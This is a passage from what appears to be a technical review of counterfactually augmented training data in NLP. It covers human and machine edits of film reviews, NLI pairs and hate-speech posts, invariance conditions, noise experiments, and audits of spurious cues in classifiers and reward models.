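Under this reading, the editor simulates the review that the same person would have written about the same film if they had held the opposite opinion, rather than changing the cause of a label. The edits break the link between *y* and *x*₂ under either reading, so training on the pairs should help.

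Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the text or the reverse. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), which uses a similar linear model to study incomplete edits, treats both sentiment analysis and NLI as anticausal, meaning that the label causes the text. Eisenstein calls the question "somewhat vexed" because the label can come from the writer's intention or from an annotator's interpretation.

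In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to determine whether the text or the rating came first in individual reviews. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the scores with the star rating. If the rating was closer to the average of all sentences, they inferred that the writer had weighed the points before choosing a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first. By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. However, the test classifies every review by whichever average is closer to its rating, so it could produce a near-even split even if all the reviews had been written in the same way.

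### Counterfactual invariance without edited texts

The causal direction matters more for methods that try to remove a spurious correlation without edited texts. Ordinary data never contains the same review in two genres, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must meet on observed data.

If the label causes the text, the predictor's outputs must be independent of genre among reviews with the same label. If the text causes the label and a confounder links label and genre, the outputs must be independent of genre across all reviews. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard real information. For example, if reviewers in a dataset like romances better than horror films, a predictor that scores every review correctly will give romances higher scores on average. Forcing the averages to be equal would make it less accurate.

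Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that it correlated with the rating. They then switched the markers and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 1.4% with the penalty that fits anticausal data and at least 2.8% with the other penalty. In a more natural test, BERT predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, which shouldn't matter for this task. The mismatched penalty made BERT more sensitive to the swaps than having no penalty did.

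Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because a predictor can meet them on average and still change its answer on individual texts. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the same conditions from weaker assumptions and describes this kind of independence as one of the only testable consequences of invariance.

Veitch and colleagues note that training on counterfactual examples avoids the gap, and they cite the 2020 paper among the works that use such examples. But the editors in the 2020 paper changed each review's verdict and kept its genre, while invariance concerns what happens when the genre changes and the verdict stays the same. The revised reviews remove a correlation from the training data, but they don't include the same opinion written in two genres.

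Spurious features cannot be identified from data alone. As Eisenstein argued, identifying them requires knowledge of the language and the task. Veitch and colleagues supply this knowledge by naming the irrelevant factor in advance, while Kaushik and colleagues rely on the editors to supply it.

Researchers have since applied these ideas to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and can learn to favour long answers over good ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses an independence condition instead of counterfactual pairs, because it is very hard to rewrite an answer at half its length and change nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses counterfactual pairs that differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter. Since such edits can also shift irrelevant features, it adds pairs labelled as ties to train the model to ignore them. The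 reward model in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives nearly the same average score to short and long answers to mathematical problems. The independence conditions concern averages of this kind, which do not show how the score of a particular answer would change with its length.

### Replacing words with noise

If the words that editors changed (the rationales) correspond to *x*₁ in the two-feature model and all other words to *x*₂, then adding noise to the rationales in the training data should make a trained model rely more on spurious features and hurt its accuracy most out of domain. Adding noise to the other words should reduce in-domain accuracy somewhat but do less harm out of domain, or even help. The third and fourth rows of the table above show this pattern.

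Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,700 original training reviews and replaced between 10% and 100% of either the rationales or the other words with random words from the vocabulary. They trained models on these altered reviews and tested them on unaltered text. The out-of-domain test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Each cell shows accuracy without noise, then with all rationales replaced, then with all other words replaced.

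| Test data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 87.8 / 76.7 / 78.0 | 81.5 / 63.8 / 71.7 | 87.4 / 69.0 / 71.3 |
| Revised film reviews | 51.8 / 17.1 / 74.3 | 49.4 / 29.7 / 66.1 | 82.2 / 31.8 / 81.0 |
| Amazon | 73.2 / 46.5 / 76.9 | 65.4 / 44.2 / 68.4 | 76.2 / 56.1 / 61.8 |
| Twitter | 62.5 / 50.1 / 66.4 | 59.3 / 50.0 / 58.0 | 76.4 / 52.6 / 58.7 |
| Yelp | 79.9 / 51.5 / 81.4 | 71.2 / 46.4 / 75.4 | 83.7 / 52.3 / 70.1 |

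The SVM behaved much as predicted. Without the rationales, it lost 11 points on film reviews and 28.4 on Yelp (the paper's text says 28.7), where it barely beat chance. Without the other words, it lost 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp and nearly 4 on both Amazon and Twitter. The second set of results is more striking because the other words make up most of a review.

The SVM's accuracy on the revised reviews is the clearest sign of what it had learned. When trained without rationales, it classified only 17.1% of them correctly, far below chance. It must have relied on words that the editors left in place, which appear with the opposite label in the revised reviews. Some of these words may again have expressed genuine opinions.

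BERT fits the prediction less well. With the rationales replaced, it lost 18.4 points on film reviews and 31.4 on Yelp. With the other words replaced, it lost 16.1 points on film reviews, 13.6 on Yelp and 17.7 on Twitter, so the supposed benefit outside film reviews is only a slightly smaller loss on Yelp, and it is absent on Twitter. One possible reason is that BERT, unlike the SVM, depends on word order and context, and replacing most of a review's words with random ones leaves little of either.

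Small amounts of noise on the other words seemed to help BERT. With 10% of them replaced, its accuracy on Yelp rose from 83.7% to 85.4%. But accuracy rose more, to 88.3%, when the researchers replaced 10% of the words that an automatic method had marked as most influential, which should have lowered it. The score without noise was probably too low, so these gains are weak evidence.

The SVM's starting accuracy in the noise experiment, 87.8%, is also odd. Kaushik and colleagues reported 80.0% in 2020 for an SVM trained on the same 1,700 reviews, and a different table in the 2021 paper's appendix repeats that figure. The 2020 paper gives 87.8% for an SVM trained on 19,000 reviews. The 2021 paper doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers may have scored the SVM on the tuning set, which had 245 reviews, instead of the test set, which had 488. Every SVM score on film reviews in this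 experiment, original or revised, corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 245. Comparisons within the experiment remain useful, but its in-domain scores shouldn't be compared with those of the 2020 paper.

The researchers repeated the experiment on an older set of longer film reviews, in which annotators had highlighted the rationales without rewriting anything. Longformer, a BERT-like model for long texts, lost 14 points in-domain and 26.4 on Yelp without the rationales. Without the other words, it lost 17.3 points in-domain. The paper reports a gain of 3.9 points on Yelp in that case, but its table shows a loss of 3.9, from 88.6% to 84.7%, which is still much smaller than the in-domain loss.

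The NLI experiments used BERT and SNLI pairs with at least ten words highlighted as rationales. No neutral pairs had that many, so the model only had to distinguish entailment from contradiction. Replacing the rationales lowered accuracy by about 20 points in-domain and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on four other test sets, two of revised pairs and two from MultiNLI. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in-domain and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other four sets.

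These pairs had more rationale words than other words, however, so noise on the rationales also destroyed more of the text. The appendix has a fairer comparison, on pairs with similar numbers of both. Across the four sets, the model lost 15.4 to 21.7 points when noise replaced the rationales and 4.4 to 15.0 points when it replaced the other words. The difference is smaller but in the same direction. With the other words replaced, the model now lost 15.1 points in-domain, about as much as it lost on one of the MultiNLI sets.

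The researchers also tested whether a program could find the rationales instead of people, using two automatic methods on the film reviews. One picked the words with the highest attention weights in a Bi-LSTM, and the other picked the words with the greatest influence on a prediction, as measured by gradients. The results no longer followed the predicted pattern. When the researchers replaced all the attention-picked words, the SVM lost about 4 points both in-domain and on Yelp. BERT lost only 1 point on Yelp when they replaced the gradient-picked words, but it fell to 53.1% when they replaced everything else. The words that most influence a trained model's predictions are evidently not the ones that people consider decisive, as one would expect if the model relies on shortcuts.

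Kaushik and colleagues "freely acknowledge the speculative nature" of their analysis. They point out that a spurious correlation can survive a change of domain. For example, a link between genre and verdict in book reviews may disappear for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. This is true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because it can be used to explain away any case where noise on the other words fails to help. The larger out-of-domain losses from noise on the rationales are better evidence for the theory. They appeared for every model trained on the edited reviews and in the main NLI experiment.

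### Highlighting instead of rewriting

If rationales matter because they direct a model to the right words, highlighting them might be enough, without revising the text. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), a study from the same lab, tried two existing methods of training neural networks on highlights, using 1,200 film reviews. The first trains one model both to predict the label and to mark the rationales. The second extracts likely rationales and passes only those to a classifier, so a mention of the film's genre can influence the prediction only if the extractor selects it.

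Highlights did little for the in-domain accuracy of ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, but they helped on other reviews. On Yelp, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.6% with joint training and to 94.7% with extraction. On Amazon, it rose from 72.8% to 75.5% and 84.2%, respectively. On tweets, both BERT and ELECTRA did slightly worse with extraction.

Highlights on a quarter of the reviews were often enough. With joint training, they raised BERT's accuracy on Amazon from 78.1% to 85.3% and ELECTRA's on Yelp from 79.0% to 84.5%. According to the paper's introduction, both models gained about 6% on both datasets, but in its results BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose only from 86.8% to 86.9%.

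Highlights brought no clear benefit on NLI, and joint training lowered ELECTRA's score on MultiNLI by 4 or 5 points. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators had highlighted 80% of the distinct words in the NLI data at least once, compared with 21% in the film reviews. "Amazing" nearly always indicates a positive review, but almost any word can support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the other sentence in the pair. The two-feature model can't represent this dependence because it gives *x*₁ a fixed effect on the label.

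## When revised texts fail to beat ordinary data, and what machine editing changes

Money spent on editing a text could instead buy another ordinary example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, compared the two at equal cost using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question to flip its answer, and kept trying until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its response. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that these workers disagreed on. This process expanded about 4,000 original questions to 17,000.

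Let *r* be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. One original question and three edits cost as much as 1 + 3*r* new questions. If *r* is a third, a budget for 1,500 new questions pays for 750 such groups, or 3,000 questions. Khashabi and colleagues found that buying edits gave better models when *r* was 0.6 or less. When *r* was a third, the advantage was about 10% on questions edited by experts and 5% on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so 5% is about 13 questions. When an edit cost as much as a new question, buying edits had no clear advantage.

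The true value of *r* is uncertain. The researchers paid $0.20 per edit and guessed that a new question would cost $0.60. For film reviews, editing can't be cheaper than collecting new ones, because users label their own reviews for free. The case for editing them therefore depends on whether a model learns something from the edits that it would not learn from more original reviews.

### The missing test on sentence pairs

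In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman ran the out-of-domain test missing from the 2020 NLI study. They used MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. To reduce the role of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and repeated each training run 20 times with different settings.

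On MultiNLI, the models trained on revised pairs beat those trained on the 1,700 originals but did no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one.

Repetition may be part of the reason. A minimal edit leaves most of a sentence unchanged, so the revised set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about 70% of the ordinary set's 60,200. The proportion was about the same for two-word and three-word sequences.

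The revisions hurt performance on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the revised set did worse on this test than both models trained on ordinary pairs and models trained on just the 1,700 originals that the revised set contains. Huang and colleagues suspected that the editors had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

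Nitish Joshi and He He confirmed this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Pairs with a negation in the hypothesis were more often contradictions in the revised data than in the original data. RoBERTa scored 49.6% on the negation test after training on revised pairs and 57.5% after training on ordinary ones. On unaltered MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, it scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

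Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in crowdsourced edits as training data, but recommended them for test sets, where they can keep a benchmark useful for longer once scores approach the maximum.

### Features that editors leave alone

Joshi and He also offer an explanation for the disappointing results, using a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something, and an editor makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. But because "two" appears once with each label, like the unchanged opinions in the film reviews, training on this pair doesn't teach a model to check the number.

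A small calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let each of three features equal the label plus independent noise of variance 1. Two features are robust, meaning their link to the label is the same in new data, and the third is spurious. Ordinary training gives all three equal weight. If editors change both robust features, the spurious one gets no weight. If they change only one, the spurious feature and the other robust feature both get no weight. The table gives the percentage of new examples that each model labels correctly.

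| Training data | Spurious link as in training | Link absent | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 87.6 | 71.8 |
| Both robust features edited | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| One robust feature edited | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Complete edits lower accuracy by 3.7 points on familiar data but help when the link disappears or reverses. Incomplete edits help only when it reverses. How much incomplete edits hurt depends on what the editors miss. If the edited feature is twice as strong as each of the others, editing it alone gives 97.7% whether the link is absent or reversed. Ordinary training gives 97.9% when the link is absent and 94.9% when it is reversed.

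Joshi and He prove a related result. They measure how far each model's output is from that of an ideal model once the spurious link has vanished. By this measure, they find that edits must cover about 77% of the robust features' combined strength to beat ordinary training, but their proof leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited robust features. Including it lowers the threshold to 50%. With either threshold, edits that cover only a small part of that strength do worse than ordinary training.

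To look for the effect in real data, they sorted the revised NLI pairs by type of edit, such as inserting words, replacing single words or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 revised pairs with one type of edit, then tested it on each type. Over five samples of the data, the model trained on insertions averaged 79.0% on insertions but 57.8% on negation edits. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs averaged 66.8% on negation edits.

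The other types of edit give the theory less support. A model trained on single-word replacements beat the average for ordinary training on all six types. Ordinary training looks stronger in the paper's main results because they use one sample of ordinary pairs, which happened to score above the five-sample average on every type. The test pairs also came from the same editing process as the training edits, which may have favoured the models trained on edits.

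The results on MultiNLI don't have that problem. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But revised pairs beat ordinary pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, evidently because collecting more of them didn't add variety fast enough. With the full revised set, BERT scored 60.2%, about the same as its 59.7% with ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which has had more pretraining than BERT, can already learn from ordinary examples what it would have learned from the edits.

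Mixing a small share of edited pairs into ordinary data may be safer. When edits of a single type made up a tenth of 7,000 training pairs, RoBERTa scored between 72.9% and 73.4% on edited pairs of all types, compared with 71.4% when trained without edits. The ordinary pairs presumably helped the model keep using features that those edits did not change.

### Why sentiment gained more

Revised film reviews improved accuracy on data from other sources, while revised sentence pairs did not. The difference probably has several causes.

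One explanation for why revised texts help more in sentiment analysis than in natural language inference (NLI) is coverage. The vocabulary of praise and blame is small, so when one editor leaves a word alone, another will often change it. A model trained on the whole dataset therefore still gives most of the weight to the strongest words. In NLI, almost any word can decide the label, and 1,700 originals can't cover them all.

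The results also depend on the test data, because ignoring a cue helps only where its link to the label is weaker than in the training data. MultiNLI's hypotheses came from much the same process as SNLI's, so the same writing habits probably still predict the labels, and a model that ignores them loses useful information. Links between film genres and verdicts are much less likely to hold in reviews of kitchen appliances.

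The choice of models also made the sentiment results look stronger. The largest gains came from models without pretraining, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test RoBERTa, the model for which revised NLI pairs did worst.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the training data for detecting sexism and hate speech with human edits, keeping its size the same. On posts from other sources, BERT's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the same source as the training data, it fell by 0.03 and 0.05, respectively.

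*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, reports a drawback of training on edits. Among posts that mention gender, BERT wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones as sexist after this training, compared with 16% before. It also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%, so part of the change is that it flags more posts overall.

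Incomplete editing would produce this pattern. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". From this pair, a model learns that the word "females" separates sexist from non-sexist text, since the demand to exclude someone appears under both labels. For hate speech, mixing edits that changed identity words with edits that changed something else reduced the false alarms without lowering the overall score.

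### Does the editor have to be human?

A program could write more edits than people can, and perhaps more varied ones, but the programs available in 2020 weren't good enough. Kaushik and colleagues tried several style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text in a different tone. They trained an SVM on the original reviews and versions whose sentiment the systems had reversed. On Amazon reviews, the SVM scored between 62.9% and 74.3%, depending on the system, compared with 79.3% when it was trained with human edits.

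In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and two smaller models edit sexist and hateful posts to make them harmless, then trained classifiers on the edited posts. When the classifiers were tested on posts from other sources, human edits worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The smaller models' edits were much less useful, mainly because they often left the post sexist or hateful. One of these models changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which then entered the training data as a harmless post.

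Sen and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels, which limits the savings. At the rates paid in the 2020 NLI study, checking made up about 40% of the cost of a revised pair, so a model that wrote the revisions for free would save only about 60%.

Many researchers use a classifier as the checker instead. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B edit a text, then ran BERT on the result. If BERT's prediction hadn't changed, they sent the edit back to Llama with feedback, for several rounds if necessary. With a single plain request, 92% of edited film reviews changed BERT's prediction, but only 40% of edited SNLI premises did. With written critiques as feedback, the figures rose to nearly 100% for reviews and 57% for premises, though the extra rounds take more computing time.

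The low figures for SNLI may understate how many of the edits were good. Even after training on all of SNLI, BERT mislabelled nearly half of the premises revised by people, so many good edits would fail this check. The edits that fail may also be the most useful for training, because they are cases where the classifier's shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Results from training on machine edits are mixed. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from a plainly prompted Gemma 3 model lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two classification datasets, and that only edits from a version trained for the task raised it on both. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, adding machine edits made models less accurate on human-edited NLI pairs in English but more accurate in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

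Some researchers have dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) breaks a text into short subject-verb-object statements. A language model changes the statements that decide the label, keeps those that contain suspected spurious words, and writes a new text from them. On IMDb, BERT scored 95.4% with these rewrites and 93.2% with the human edits of 2020. On SNLI, it scored 90.1% and 88.0%. The advantage was smaller with two other models, and the human edits did slightly better with the more recent ModernBERT. These scores are in-domain, and a program can supply far more rewrites than the editors of 2020 did.

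Jin and colleagues also tested BERT on the human-edited reviews. Its accuracy was 52.3% when it was trained without rewrites and 87.2% when it was trained with them. The first figure is suspiciously low, since BERT had reached 88.3% in the 2020 paper without training on any edits.

Freer rewriting should produce more varied text, though not every kind of variety seems to help. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares 11 ways of generating extra training texts, most not aimed at flipping labels. Methods that produced a broader vocabulary did better, but those that produced a larger share of unique texts did not. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that the revised NLI pairs had a shortage of distinct word sequences, but a correlation across 11 methods is weak evidence of what caused the improvement.

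Nearly all of this work concerns small classifiers. As *COFFEQA* (2026) notes, few researchers have fine-tuned large language models on counterfactual examples, so it is unclear how much these models, which have seen far more text, would gain.

### Removing the cue and keeping the label

Edits are better justified as tests than as training data, because a test can reveal a shortcut without covering every robust feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reverses the 2020 editing task by removing a suspected cue and keeping the label, so a model that doesn't use the cue should hardly change its prediction.

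A language model looks through unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a pattern, the code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning still supports the same label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept their label. Finally, the researchers measure how far the rewrites lower the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern.

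On MultiNLI, this procedure selected ten cues, including negation in the hypothesis and high word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. This is direct evidence that models do not always learn a strong spurious correlation as a shortcut. However, when a text contained several cues, the rewrites often removed them together, so the measured effect of any one cue may be too large.

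Ravuru and Srivastava found that their sentiment models used none of the candidate cues they tested, five in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and eight in IMDb. This doesn't contradict the 2020 finding about "horror" and "romantic", because the candidates here were mostly words that express an opinion, and a model that relies on a review's meaning should predict the same label when one such word is replaced by another of the same kind. The experiment also used only BERT, trained once on each dataset.

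Researchers can test the reward models used to train chatbots in the same way. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a collection of preferred and rejected answers and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which answer people chose, but they did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for doing so, in which a language model rewrites an answer to change one quality, such as sentiment or complexity, and researchers measure how the reward changes.

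A rewrite also tends to change other things, for instance by tidying up the grammar, and these changes may affect the reward. Reber and colleagues therefore have the language model rewrite each answer twice, once to change the quality being studied and once to change it back. They compare the two rewritten versions, so that the side effects of rewriting largely cancel out.
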